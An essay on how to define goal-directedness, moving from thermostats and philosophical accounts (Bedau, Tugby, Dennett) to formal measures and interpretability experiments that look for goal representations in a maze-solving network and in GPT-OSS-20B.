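Without purposive explanations, we would lose explanations that apply to physically different devices. If someone turns the metal-strip thermostat and the electronic one down from 20 to 17, both will switch off the heating three degrees sooner. An engineer can explain the first case by the movement of a contact and the second by a change of charge, but neither explanation covers the other device. The lower setting explains both cases, and would do the same for any other thermostat. Sciences often make progress by grouping things that look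 different. *Explanations in Psychology* gives the example of missiles and the moon, whose paths turned out to follow from the same laws.

Purposive explanations don't need to add a cause to the physical ones. In each thermostat, the contact closes the circuit because of its position, and, as a critic could object, calling that position a setting adds no further cause. But if the manufacturer had used a chip instead of the strip, the heating would still have come on at 16 °C, and if the dial had been at 10, it would have stayed off in either version. So for someone who wants to know why the heating came on, the setting is more informative than the choice of materials.

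### Success, failure and benefit

When the window is open, the thermostat fails to warm the room to 20 °C. A physicist can record a setting of 20 and a temperature of 14, but "fails" sounds like an evaluation. Bedau holds that goals do involve value and that descriptive theories leave it out. He argued mainly against behavioural definitions, but he says his conclusions extend to definitions based on internal causal structure, such as feedback loops.

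On his account, benefit is necessary but not sufficient for goal-directedness. The benefit need not be real; it may be enough that an appropriate person believed or intended the system's behaviour to be valuable.

He uses "good for" to mean promoting a thing's own interests, which it has whether or not anybody else cares about them. Water is good for a plant in this sense. The whirlpool in a draining bath also needs a constant supply of water to keep going, but the water isn't good for it, because a whirlpool has no interests.

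Bedau's main evidence comes from adding a benefit to a system that had no goal. He imagines a creature whose organ of balance is a marble in a bowl. The marble moves as any marble would, but it now contributes to the creature's goal of staying upright. He argues that the benefit makes the difference, not the creature's complexity, because a complicated solar system could also contain a simple equilibrium system without anything in it having a goal.

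This reply shows only that complexity is not enough. Unlike the solar system, the creature benefits from the marble, and its other parts presumably use the marble's position as a signal to control its posture. To tell which difference matters, we need a case of control without benefit, such as the weapon that hunts down innocent people against its engineer's intentions. The hunting benefits nobody, and nobody intended it or believed it was valuable. Yet the weapon searches for people, aims at them and corrects its course when they run, so it is hard to deny that it has the goal of hitting them.

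Failure doesn't have to involve value either. The thermostat fails when its reading doesn't reach its setting, and both are physical quantities. A system can fail without making anyone worse off, and the weapon's failure would be good for everyone. In theories that base goals on self-maintenance, failure depends instead on whether the system survives, which is also a physical matter.

In a review of Tugby's *Teleology*, Alexander Bird describes a case in which the standard for success seems to come from outside the system. The printing around a thermostat's dial has slipped, so when the pointer is at "20", the thermostat heats the room to 18 °C. Another thermostat of the same design has its numbers in the right place and is set to 18, so it also heats its room to 18 °C. The two devices have exactly the same dispositions, but Bird says the one with the slipped numbers fails to achieve its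 goal, while the other succeeds.

A defender of the four-condition definition can say that both thermostats have the same goal and both attain it. The printed numbers don't affect the mechanism, and people use them only to decide where to put the pointer. The unmet goal belongs to the person who wanted 20 °C. Bird would probably not accept this, because he thinks a thermostat plausibly represents a temperature only through the intentions of its designers and users. But if materialism is true, those intentions are states of people's brains, so his view is a bigger problem for the internal definition than for materialism.

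The same is true of Bedau's view. He admits that it might turn its back on naturalism, but he offers three reasons why a gap between facts and values needn't exclude goals from nature:

- His theory links goals to value without saying what value is. If values are projections of our feelings, goals may be too, and if values are objective features of the world, so are goals.
- The relevant value isn't moral. Whether water makes a plant healthier is something that botanists can investigate.
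- Philosophers no longer agree that facts and values are sharply distinct.

A materialist who accepts these points could adopt Bedau's whole theory and treat benefit as physical health and survival. But the definition of a goal would then no longer be internal, because whether a thermostat's warmth benefits anyone depends on who is in the room.

### Directedness as a basic feature of nature

Tugby developed his own theory after finding counterexamples to behavioural definitions, and it treats directedness as irreducible. According to Bird's review of *Teleology*, the theory relies on powers, which are properties whose nature is to dispose their bearers towards some outcome. If fragility is a power, a glass is directed towards breaking even if it never leaves the cupboard.

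On Tugby's view, a system with a power has a goal only if it is also complex enough to respond to its environment and stay on course. Powers explain how a system can fail to reach a goal it still has, because something can interfere with a power without removing its direction. For example, a cat can be directed towards catching a mouse even if salmon would distract it.

A materialist can accept powers if materialism is only the view that everything is made of physical things with physical properties. Mass and charge could be powers, and Tugby's theory doesn't need a soul or a vital force. But many materialists also believe that nature has no directedness at its most basic level and that goals arise only from certain arrangements of undirected parts, so they can't accept Tugby's theory as it stands.

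Bird offers materialists a way to keep most of Tugby's account. A powers theorist says that the Earth and the Moon attract each other because of their mass alone. Armstrong would say that they do so because of their mass and a law of gravitation. The two accounts explain the actual world equally well. They disagree only about other possible worlds, since Armstrong allows that mass could exist under different laws and not produce attraction. Tugby's solutions to the problems of goal-directedness don't seem to depend on such worlds, so someone who prefers laws to powers could adopt his solutions and reject the claim that directedness is irreducible. Bird adds that Armstrong's laws also "point" from one property to another, so if powers are directed towards ends, perhaps laws are too.

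The theory also does little to distinguish systems with goals from systems without them. If every property is a power, a marble's properties are directed just as a torpedo's are, and only the torpedo's organisation sets it apart. The four-condition definition describes that organisation, and the description is the same whether the parts have irreducible powers or obey laws.

### Could something immaterial meet the conditions?

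Under this definition, something can have a goal without being made of matter. Suppose an immaterial soul contained a state that stayed the same while the soul's perceptions changed. Suppose also that the soul compared its perceptions with this state, that changing the state would redirect its activity, and that a certain perception would end the activity. The soul would then meet all four conditions for having a goal. Multiple realisability therefore extends further than many materialists would like, since it includes immaterial things.

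The definition is compatible with materialism but is not evidence for it. The evidence has to come from the second step of Armstrong's argument, the discovery that physical states play the role the definition describes. Anyone can discover this about a thermostat by opening it and examining how it works. To discover it about a person who wants a hat back, neuroscientists would have to find the state that specifies having the hat and trace how it controls the person's climbing. Even that would not establish materialism, because materialism is a claim about everything, including conscious experience, and a thermostat can meet the four conditions whether or not it experiences anything.

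The definition would also hold if materialism were false. Physiologists might find that some of the man's movements on the ladder had no sufficient cause in his body or surroundings. That would be a problem for materialism, but the man's wish for his hat could still meet the four conditions for a goal, whatever the wish was made of.

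## Does the intentional stance do better?

If the wind blows a man's hat onto a roof, anyone who sees it can predict that he will look for a ladder. They need to know that he wants the hat and saw where it landed, but nothing about his brain. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) builds a theory of belief and desire on predictions like this one. On Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent.

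### How to attribute a goal

Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with two other strategies. In the physical stance, you predict a system's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, you assume that the system will work as designed. Most people can predict when an alarm clock will ring, for example, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

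In the intentional stance, you work out which desires a system ought to have and which beliefs it ought to have given its purpose and place in the world, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to satisfy those desires. Dennett's rule for beliefs is to attribute every truth that is relevant to the system's interests and available from its experience. For people, you attribute basic desires, including those for survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain, and a desire for whatever they believe to be the best means to these. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a lie from someone the believer had good reason to trust.

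The intentional stance needs beliefs because you can predict almost nothing from a desire alone. A man who wants his hat back will run to the river if he thinks it blew in. The stance also needs the surroundings, because you work out what people believe from what they could see and hear. Dennett's version therefore relies on both beliefs and surroundings, which an internal definition leaves out.

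The surroundings also help determine what a belief is about. Dennett at first grants a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its state is about a particular boiler only because someone attached it to that boiler. The same is true of the gas capsule, which could regulate either temperature or pressure depending on how it was connected.

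Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat an eye that recognises shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. The more of these connections it has, the fewer other jobs it could do without its internal state changing. He sees no point between the thermostat and a person at which real representation begins. In a piece for Philosophy Now, he puts "wants" and "belief" in inverted commas when he writes that a thermostat wants a certain temperature and updates its belief about the current one.

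### Are the patterns real?

Dennett admits that his presentation has sometimes suggested that whether a system has beliefs depends on the observer, but he rejects this reading. He holds that an observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact.

An obvious objection is that the intentional stance works for everything. Dennett's own example is a lectern, which we could treat as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move. Dennett replies that we already knew what it would do and chose its beliefs and desires to fit, so the interpretation doesn't improve our predictions.

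This reply seems to make goals depend on how much the observer already knows. Dennett argues that Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone, much as an engineer can predict a thermostat, would still miss something. If they watched a stockbroker order 500 shares, they could predict each movement of his fingers but might not notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

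In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) makes this idea more precise. A pattern in some data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete listing. One of his examples is a picture of 900 dots, in which blocks of ten black dots alternate with blocks of ten white ones. A complete listing takes 900 bits, one for each dot. "Ten black, ten white, and so on" takes far fewer, even with a list of misprinted dots added. As the misprints increase, the list grows until the description is no shorter than the complete listing, and then there is no pattern left.

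He applies the test to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, someone could arrange the cells into a computer that plays chess. To predict its next move from the rule, you would have to update a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. If you realised that the cells were playing chess, you could predict the move by looking for a good one.

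Two patterns can be equally real even if they conflict. Dennett imagines two people whose interpretations of a woman called Ella both predict her behaviour well but disagree about some important decisions. Each person treats the failures of their own interpretation as noise. He holds that if neither does better in the long run, no deeper fact determines which of them has found her real beliefs. If so, there would also be no fact about which of two goals a person had. Defenders of internal definitions can hope for a more definite answer, at least for a thermostat, because its dial is set to either 20 or 17.

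The marble in the bowl passes the compression test, because "it heads for the bottom" is a short and accurate summary of many paths. Dennett could object that we already knew this from physics, as he does with the lectern, but the Martians also already knew what the stockbroker would do, and he still holds that the stockbroker has beliefs. He seems willing to accept cases like the marble in a very weak sense, since he says the stance works "at least a little bit" even for lightning.

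### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Several researchers have tried to make Dennett's idea exact. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg compare the hypothesis that a system is an agent pursuing a goal with the hypothesis that it is a device that merely turns inputs into outputs. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* explains that their agent is "ε-greedy", meaning it usually takes the best action for its goal but acts at random with probability ε. Their method gives simpler goals a higher prior probability, then uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that the system is an agent.

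Suppose a mouse can turn left or right, and it turns towards the cheese ten times in a row. If ε is 0.2, an agent that wants cheese turns towards it with probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, so the probability of doing so ten times is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.35. For a device that turns at random, the probability is 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.001. The evidence therefore favours the agent by about 357 to one. But a device that always turns towards the smell of cheese would make all ten turns with probability 1, so it fits the evidence better than the agent does. In such a simple maze, one short rule describes the behaviour without mentioning a goal. In a large maze, a device might need a separate rule for each junction, and a preference for simplicity would then favour the agent. By this reasoning, a thermostat would probably be a device, because "on below 20 °C" is already as short as any description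 of its goal.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* compares the goal only with random behaviour. Its measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Let π be the system's actual policy, meaning the probability with which it takes each option in each situation. For a given utility function U, the paper constructs model policies that pursue U with varying competence and are otherwise as random as possible. When there is a single decision, the model's probability of choosing option d after observing s is proportional to

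exp(β E[U | d, s])

where E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of that option. The number β stands for rationality. At zero the model chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more and more reliably. The score of the actual policy is

MEG<sub>U</sub>(π) = max<sub>β</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[ Σ<sub>D</sub> ( log π<sub>β</sub>(D | Pa<sub>D</sub>) − log(1/n<sub>D</sub>) ) ]

Here D is a decision, Pa<sub>D</sub> is what the decision depends on, n<sub>D</sub> is the number of options and π<sub>β</sub> is the model policy. The formula gives the improvement in prediction over a random guess, using the β that predicts best.

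In the paper's example, a mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and U is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The model's probability of moving towards the cheese is e<sup>β</sup>/(e<sup>β</sup> + e<sup>−β</sup>), which equals 0.8 when β = log 2, or about 0.69. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then

0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 ≈ −0.50

A random guess gives log 0.5, which is about −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

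A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because β can be negative. The paper suggests giving such policies a negative score instead, but leaves this out for simplicity. As defined, the measure doesn't distinguish a controller that seeks 20 °C from one that avoids it.

The researchers tried the measure on a simulated agent that has to reach a target square in a 4 by 10 grid while the wind pushes it towards a cliff. The more often the agent acted at random, the lower its score. When they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, optimal agents scored lower for the goal of reaching the target, because it was easier to reach by luck. The score stayed high when the researchers allowed any utility function over positions in the grid. The agent headed for the nearest target squares, so it seemed to be aiming only for those. This is the earlier problem of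 how specifically to describe a goal, and the narrower description tends to score higher on this measure.

The result also depends on which variables the researchers choose. If the utility function can be about the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what the system does. The lectern example has the same problem. The paper avoids it by choosing variables that exclude the actions.

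The measure depends on the actual environment. To calculate it, researchers must be able to run different policies there, and two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different places. The measure also uses the true expected utilities, so the mouse is modeled as if it understood the maze, and a hungry mouse in a maze with no cheese scores zero. Dennett's informal method handles this case better, because he can say that the mouse wants cheese and falsely believes there is some.

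### Goal and environment in one object

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, allow for false beliefs by ignoring the true environment. They note that writers on agency disagree about whether thermostats are agents. They leave open what a true agent is and ask only when a system behaves as if it were one.

Let S be the set of signals a system can receive and A the set of actions it can take. The system's policy takes in signals and gives out actions, possibly at random, and its response can change with everything that has happened so far. A teleo-environment works the other way round. It takes in actions, and at each step it gives out a pair from

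S × {⊤, ⊥}

consisting of a signal and a marker, where ⊤ means success and ⊥ means no success. The policy receives the signal but never the marker. A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy has a higher probability of producing ⊤ at least once. If it is optimal, we may attribute to the system the belief that it is in that environment and the goal of producing ⊤.

One object thus represents both the goal and the imagined environment, and McGregor and colleagues say that the two can't easily be separated. If we change the goal, we can keep the behaviour the same by changing the belief. The controller that gives a positive output below 20 °C and a negative one above acts like an agent that wants 20 °C and believes that a positive output warms the room. It also acts like an agent that wants to get as far as possible from 20 °C and believes that a positive output cools the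 room. Similarly, the thermostat with the faulty sensor behaves just like one that wants 17 °C and has an accurate sensor.

An agent's goal also affects which beliefs we should attribute to it. In an example from the paper, an agent either succeeds at once and enters situation X, or fails and enters situation Y. It can't tell X from Y. Only action A brings success in X, and only action B does in Y. Suppose X is nine times as likely as Y, and the goal is to succeed at least once. Taking A achieves this with probability 0.9, because an agent in X has already succeeded but A fails in Y. Taking B always achieves it. The best policy is therefore to act as if the agent were certainly in Y, even though the probability of Y is only 0.1. McGregor and colleagues show that we can always update the attributed beliefs in this way, as if the agent had learned that it hadn't yet succeeded.

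McGregor and colleagues also prove that every policy without randomness is the only optimal one for some teleo-environment, such as one where any departure from the policy makes success impossible. A policy with randomness is also optimal in an environment where success is impossible whatever the system does. So behaviour alone never shows that a system is not an agent in this sense. They accept that their framework doesn't determine which attributions are better, and suspect that the answer will involve limits on memory and other resources.

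### Interpreting a machine's internal state

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether we can assign meanings to a system's internal states so that it appears to update beliefs and act rationally on them. Unlike Dennett, they don't require this interpretation to improve our predictions, only to be consistent with how the system works.

They represent the system as a stochastic Moore machine, which has five parts:

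- M, the set of its internal states
- I, the set of inputs it can receive
- O, the set of outputs it can give
- μ, a rule that gives the probability μ(m′ | i, m) of moving to state m′ when the machine is in state m and receives input i
- ω, a rule that gives the output ω(m) for each state m

An interpretation adds an imagined world, which consists of a set H of hidden states and a model κ. κ(h′, i | h, a) is the probability that the world moves from h to h′ and sends the machine input i after the machine takes action a. The interpretation also has a map ψ from the machine's states to beliefs, where ψ(h | m) is the probability that the machine assigns to h when it is in state m.

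The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs change as Bayes' theorem requires. Whenever input i can take the machine from m to m′, and the model κ allows that input, the new belief must be

ψ(h′ | m′) = Σ<sub>h</sub> κ(h′, i | h, ω(m)) ψ(h | m) / Σ<sub>h, h″</sub> κ(h″, i | h, ω(m)) ψ(h | m)

This makes the machine a reasoner but doesn't yet give it a goal. For that, Biehl and Virgo add a reward r(h, a) for taking action a in hidden state h. The imagined world is now a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard kind of problem in which an agent tries to collect as much reward as it can without seeing the whole state of the world. Each output must be the one that an optimal agent with the same belief would choose:

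ω(m) = π*(ψ(m))

where π* is the optimal policy. If both conditions hold, they call the machine together with the POMDP an agent.

Their worked example is a machine whose internal state is a number m between 0 and 1. If m is 0.5, the machine gives output 2. It then moves to 0.648 if it receives input 1, and to 0.12 if it receives input 2. In the interpretation, m is the probability that a hidden object is in state 1 and not in state 2. After output 2, the object is in state 1 with probability 0.5 if it was there before and 0.4 if it wasn't, which makes 0.45 on average. Input 1 arrives with probability 0.9 if the object is in state 1 and 0.4 if it is in state 2. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of state 1 after input 1 is

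(0.45 × 0.9)/(0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.405/0.625 = 0.648

The machine moves to this number. Biehl and Virgo rely on Edward Sondik for the proof that the outputs are optimal. Sondik published the problem and its solution in 1978.

The real environment appears nowhere in the definition. M, I, O, μ and ω describe the machine, while H, κ and r are mathematical objects that the interpreter supplies. Whether a consistent interpretation exists therefore depends on the machine alone, as Biehl and Virgo say. The machine's model of its surroundings may be completely wrong, because consistency requires only that its beliefs and actions fit together. Even a machine with no outputs could have an interpretation in which it influences the hidden states. The original work on the free energy principle, a theory in neuroscience, also treats physical systems as reasoners but derives their models from their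 actual surroundings.

A simple thermostat fits the definition. It has one state for when the last reading was cold and another for when it was warm, and it heats only in the first. In the interpretation, the sensor is always right, heating usually warms a cold room but makes no difference to a warm one, and the reward is for warmth, minus a small penalty for heating. The thermostat's beliefs then change as they should, and its outputs are optimal. It still fits the definition if someone puts it in a drawer or connects it to an air conditioner, because neither change affects the machine itself. The definition also handles the hungry mouse in a maze without cheese, since the mouse's search can be optimal for a maze that has some.

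The definition thus meets the weaker restriction on the environment, which excludes only actual surroundings. It doesn't meet the stronger one, because a machine counts as an agent only if its outputs are optimal in some imagined world. Similarly, it meets the restriction that allows false beliefs but not the one that rules out beliefs altogether. The goal exists only in the reward function. No part of the machine has to store it, and the machine never observes a reward. In the four-condition definition, by contrast, the goal is a state that someone could find and change.

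The definition also excludes very little, because any deterministic machine can be interpreted in a way that satisfies it. In this interpretation, the hidden states are copies of the machine's own states, so the imagined world always changes exactly as the machine does. The reward is 1 for the output the machine actually gives in each state, and 0 for any other. The machine's beliefs then update correctly and its outputs are optimal, so it has the goal of doing whatever it does. Dennett's compression test gives a reason to dismiss such interpretations, because specifying that goal requires listing everything the machine does. "Keep the room warm without wasting heat" is much shorter than a record of every time the heating switched on or off over a winter. But this reason depends on how useful the description is, not on the machine's internal state.

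### A search program and a lookup table

Imagine two programs that play noughts and crosses. One looks ahead to the end of the game, scores the possible results and picks the best move. The other has a table listing a move for each of the 4,520 positions where a player has to move. Someone filled in the table by running the first program, so the two programs always make the same moves.

Every behavioural version of the intentional stance treats the two programs alike because they have the same policy. They get the same score for goal-directedness and are optimal for the same teleo-environments. "It plays to win" also describes their behaviour much more briefly than the table does, so by Dennett's compression test the pattern is equally real in both. Biehl and Virgo's definition concerns internal states, so it could distinguish the programs, but only if we describe the machines in enough detail.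 If we treat a machine's state as just the last position it received, the two programs are the same machine.

Under the four-condition definition, the search program has a goal, but the table only records the moves of something that had one. Reversing the scores redirects the search program, as it did the chess program. The table contains no scores, so redirecting it would require rewriting its entries one by one, like the rules of the robot in the maze.

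Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test for real patterns, which might also separate the two programs. He asks how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern, and argues that a short program could compute the interpretation if the pattern is genuine. Both programs should pass if the pattern is "makes winning moves", but the table should fail if the pattern is "considers several moves and rejects the worse ones", because the table never has a state that stands for a move under consideration.

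Dennett accepts that there are limits on what could be inside a real believer. As a system's inputs and abilities increase, the complexity needed to produce its behaviour tends to grow far faster, so a brain can't be a giant lookup table and must represent things compactly. But he treats this as a discovery about how believers work, and his order of explanation is the reverse of an internal definition's. We first find that the intentional stance works for a system, and only then try to interpret some of its internal states as representations.

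### Should a definition depend on behaviour alone?

Some AI safety researchers argue that the table and the search program must be equally goal-directed. People want to know whether an AI system is goal-directed in order to predict other things about it, such as whether it is safe, and safety depends only on what the system does. If two systems that behaved identically in every possible situation could differ in goal-directedness, the difference would be useless for these predictions. On this view, researchers may have to study a program's code because nobody can observe its behaviour in every situation, but the code is only evidence of goal-directedness and not part of its definition.

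This argument assumes that goal-directedness has to determine safety by itself. Anger, for comparison, is not defined by behaviour, but knowing that someone is angry helps you predict whether they will hit you. Two equally angry people may still behave differently if one is tired and goes to bed, and someone pretending to be angry can behave just as an angry person would.

The argument also gets the direction of causation wrong. Two diseases with exactly the same symptoms would still be two diseases, even if patients cared only about the symptoms, because a disease causes its symptoms and different causes can have the same effect. Likewise, if a goal is one of the causes of behaviour, a system with a goal and a system without one can behave identically.

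Nobody ever knows how a system would behave in every situation, so the causes of its behaviour are worth knowing even if, as a defender of the behavioural view could argue, only behaviour matters in practice. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, combined a neural network that judges positions with a search through possible continuations. The network plays well even without the search, so in ordinary positions an observer might not notice whether the program was searching. Knowing this would help the observer predict its play in unfamiliar positions. A perfect lookup table for Go would be far too large to build, so it is a poor guide to how we should classify existing systems.

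*Measuring Goal-Directedness* uses a behavioural measure but partly concedes the point. It says that methods based on a neural network's mechanisms could have advantages, because they might identify what the system is pursuing and keep working when its situation changes. It favours behavioural methods for now because research on such mechanisms is still at an early stage.

Another reason to want an internal definition is that people also ask what human beings want, often to help them get it. Someone too ill to move may want a glass of water just as much as someone who gets up and fetches one. Behaviourists can try to describe what the patient would do if able to move, but the examples of Scheffler's cat and the salmon showed how hard it is to make such descriptions work.

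The intentional stance handles failure better than the older behavioural definitions because it can explain a failure by a false belief. It is worse than the internal definitions at excluding systems without goals, and it can't avoid referring to knowledge. The table compares the main kinds of definition and lists Dennett's version of the intentional stance separately from the version based on interpreting a machine's states.

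| Definition | Use of knowledge | Use of environment | Does a thermostat have a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernetic | Signals from the goal, but no beliefs or predictions | The goal is a relation to something outside the system | Yes, while it regulates a room |
| Control-theoretic | A sensor signal | The control loop runs through real or imagined surroundings | Yes, the temperature on its dial |
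| Internal condition | None, only a part that could compare signals | None for having a goal, though surroundings help to fix its content | Yes, even in a drawer |
| Organisational | None for integration, simple sensing for self-regulation | Self-maintenance needs outside supplies, and integration can vary with the inputs | No |
| Intentional stance, Dennett's version | Beliefs, most of them true | Actual surroundings, which guide the attribution of beliefs | Yes, in a minimal sense |
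| Intentional stance, interpreted machine | Beliefs, which may be false | Imagined surroundings only | Yes, even in a drawer |

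## Can goals be found inside trained AI systems?

An engineer can point to a thermostat's setting, but nobody designs the inside of a neural network that way. Training adjusts a huge set of numbers called weights, which the network uses to compute further numbers, called activations, from each input. Researchers can look for a goal by trying to read it from the activations, or by changing them and seeing whether the network behaves differently.

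### Reading a state and changing it

Researchers usually read a network's activations by training a probe, a small separate classifier. They record the activations for many inputs, label each recording with the fact they want to detect, and train the probe to predict the label from the activations. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a well-known example, a language model called Othello-GPT. Its makers trained it on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. Probes trained on its activations could still classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%.

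A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the network uses it. Suppose an electronic thermostat copies its setting from a memory chip to a small display. A probe attached to the display could read the setting, but changing the number on the display would not affect the heating, because the switch takes the setting from the chip. A powerful probe may also compute something from the activations that the network itself never computes.

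An intervention changes only the state. If the behaviour then changes as predicted, the state helps control it. A probe cannot show this, because a state and a behaviour can be correlated without either causing the other, as the display and the heating are.

However, an intervention that redirects behaviour doesn't prove that the state is a goal, because changing a belief can redirect behaviour too. Warming a thermostat's sensor changes the heating just as turning the dial does, but only the dial changes the target temperature. To tell a goal from a belief, researchers also need to know whether the state simply follows the input. The independence condition in the four-condition definition addresses this.

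### A network that looks for cheese

The best-known intervention of this kind is in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). They studied a network with 3.5 million weights that other researchers had trained to find cheese in computer-generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always within the five-by-five block of squares in the top-right corner. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

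Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the two. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. Predictions based on three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the point where the routes divided, were right 82.4% of the time. The network was more likely to go for cheese that was close by, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it.

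About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. In 11 of these channels, the high values appeared where the cheese was. The researchers replaced the activations in these 11 channels with ones recorded in a different maze. The network's most likely move at the dividing point changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence behaviour mainly through the location of the cheese, though they seem to carry some other information too.

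In another experiment, the researchers changed a single number out of the 32,768 in that layer, setting it to 5.5. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and calculated

(p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>…p<sub>n</sub>)<sup>1/n</sup>

where p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>n</sub> are the probabilities of the n moves on the direct route to that square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. These figures are not success rates. With a probability of 0.647 for each move, the network would complete a ten-step route without a single deviation only about 1.3% of the time, although it might still arrive after some wasted moves.

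The control was also incomplete. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any change to the activations, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as representations of a goal, but they are more like a record of where the cheese is. They change whenever the cheese moves, so they fail the independence condition, as the bend of a thermostat's strip does. Another of the team's results supports this interpretation. The researchers calculated the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted it while the network was running. The network became much less likely to go for the cheese, often behaving as if it could not see any. Adding the difference had no effect. If the difference had represented how strongly the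 network sought cheese, adding it should have made the network seek cheese more.

The weights that turn these channels into movements presumably make the network approach cheese rather than avoid it. The experiments did not alter the weights.

Later work on a similar network came closer to changing the network's goal. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes a network that learned to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, and then a gem. In a test maze with no locks, it could go straight to any of the four objects, but it went to the blue key first 93% of the time. When the researcher added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, the network went to the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time.

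In this network, the same channels responded to all four objects, at different strengths, and no object had its own channels. Their values were strongly negative in areas the network still had to visit, and rose towards zero as it collected each object. Setting these values to zero in part of the maze made the network avoid that part every time, although nothing blocked its way.

Adding 4.8 to the activations changed which object the network went for, not just where it expected to find one. But these activations normally rise when the network has already collected something, so the change may have made it behave as if it already had the blue key. In that case, the change altered the network's belief about its progress rather than its goal. The author also warns that such changes may not work through the pathway the network normally uses to select a target.

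### A language model in a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* applies both methods to GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model had to move through a square grid to a goal square, one step at a time. It received the whole grid as text because it had done badly in earlier trials when part of the grid was hidden. The model attempted each of 300 grids ten times. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes.

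The researchers first compared the model's moves with the best possible ones. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 66.6% in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as always heading right.

They also tested whether the model could pursue one thing as a means to another. When a locked door blocked the way, it collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its mistakes were moves towards the key. The paper suggests the model had learned from its training text that keys matter in games.

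The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations, recorded just before and just after it reasoned about its move. The probes classified each square as the model's character, the goal, a wall or open floor. A probe that could detect complex patterns was right about 70% of the time overall and 75.7% of the time on grids 11 squares wide, where a simpler, linear probe was right 39.1% of the time. The better probe usually located the character and the goal to within two squares, but it was poor at identifying walls. The accuracy of the reconstructed grid fell from about 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterward.

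With this decoded map, the researchers could ask whether the model's mistakes made sense given what it took the grid to be like.

| Grid width | Moves that were best in the real grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Mistakes that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
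| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

Overall, 57.9% of the model's mistaken moves would have been correct on the decoded map. The paper takes this as evidence that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. That is plausible, but some of the agreement must be chance, because in an open grid two of the four possible moves usually lead closer to any given square. At every width, the model's moves also fitted the real grid at least as well as they fitted the decoded map. The paper attributes this to the decoding method, which picks only the most likely goal position when the activations suggest several. When the researchers allowed up to ten candidate positions, the decoded maps fitted the moves better than the real grid did, but this is a more lenient test.

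Another probe tried to decode the model's next ten moves. It had to predict them all at once, so that it couldn't build a plausible route from its own earlier guesses. It got the first move right 66.5% of the time from activations recorded after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5% from activations recorded before. But it predicted the longer route better from the activations recorded before reasoning. With those, it got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, whereas random guessing would succeed in about 0.1%. Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat, because even a probe that had learned only that characters tend to keep going in the same direction would do better.

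The interventions were much less successful. The researchers took pairs of grids in which the character or the goal was in a different place, so that no move was right in both. They then replaced some of the model's activations for one grid with those for the other. Doing this in a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. The move changed every time when they did it in all layers at once, provided they replaced the activations for the text of the grid or those immediately before the answer.

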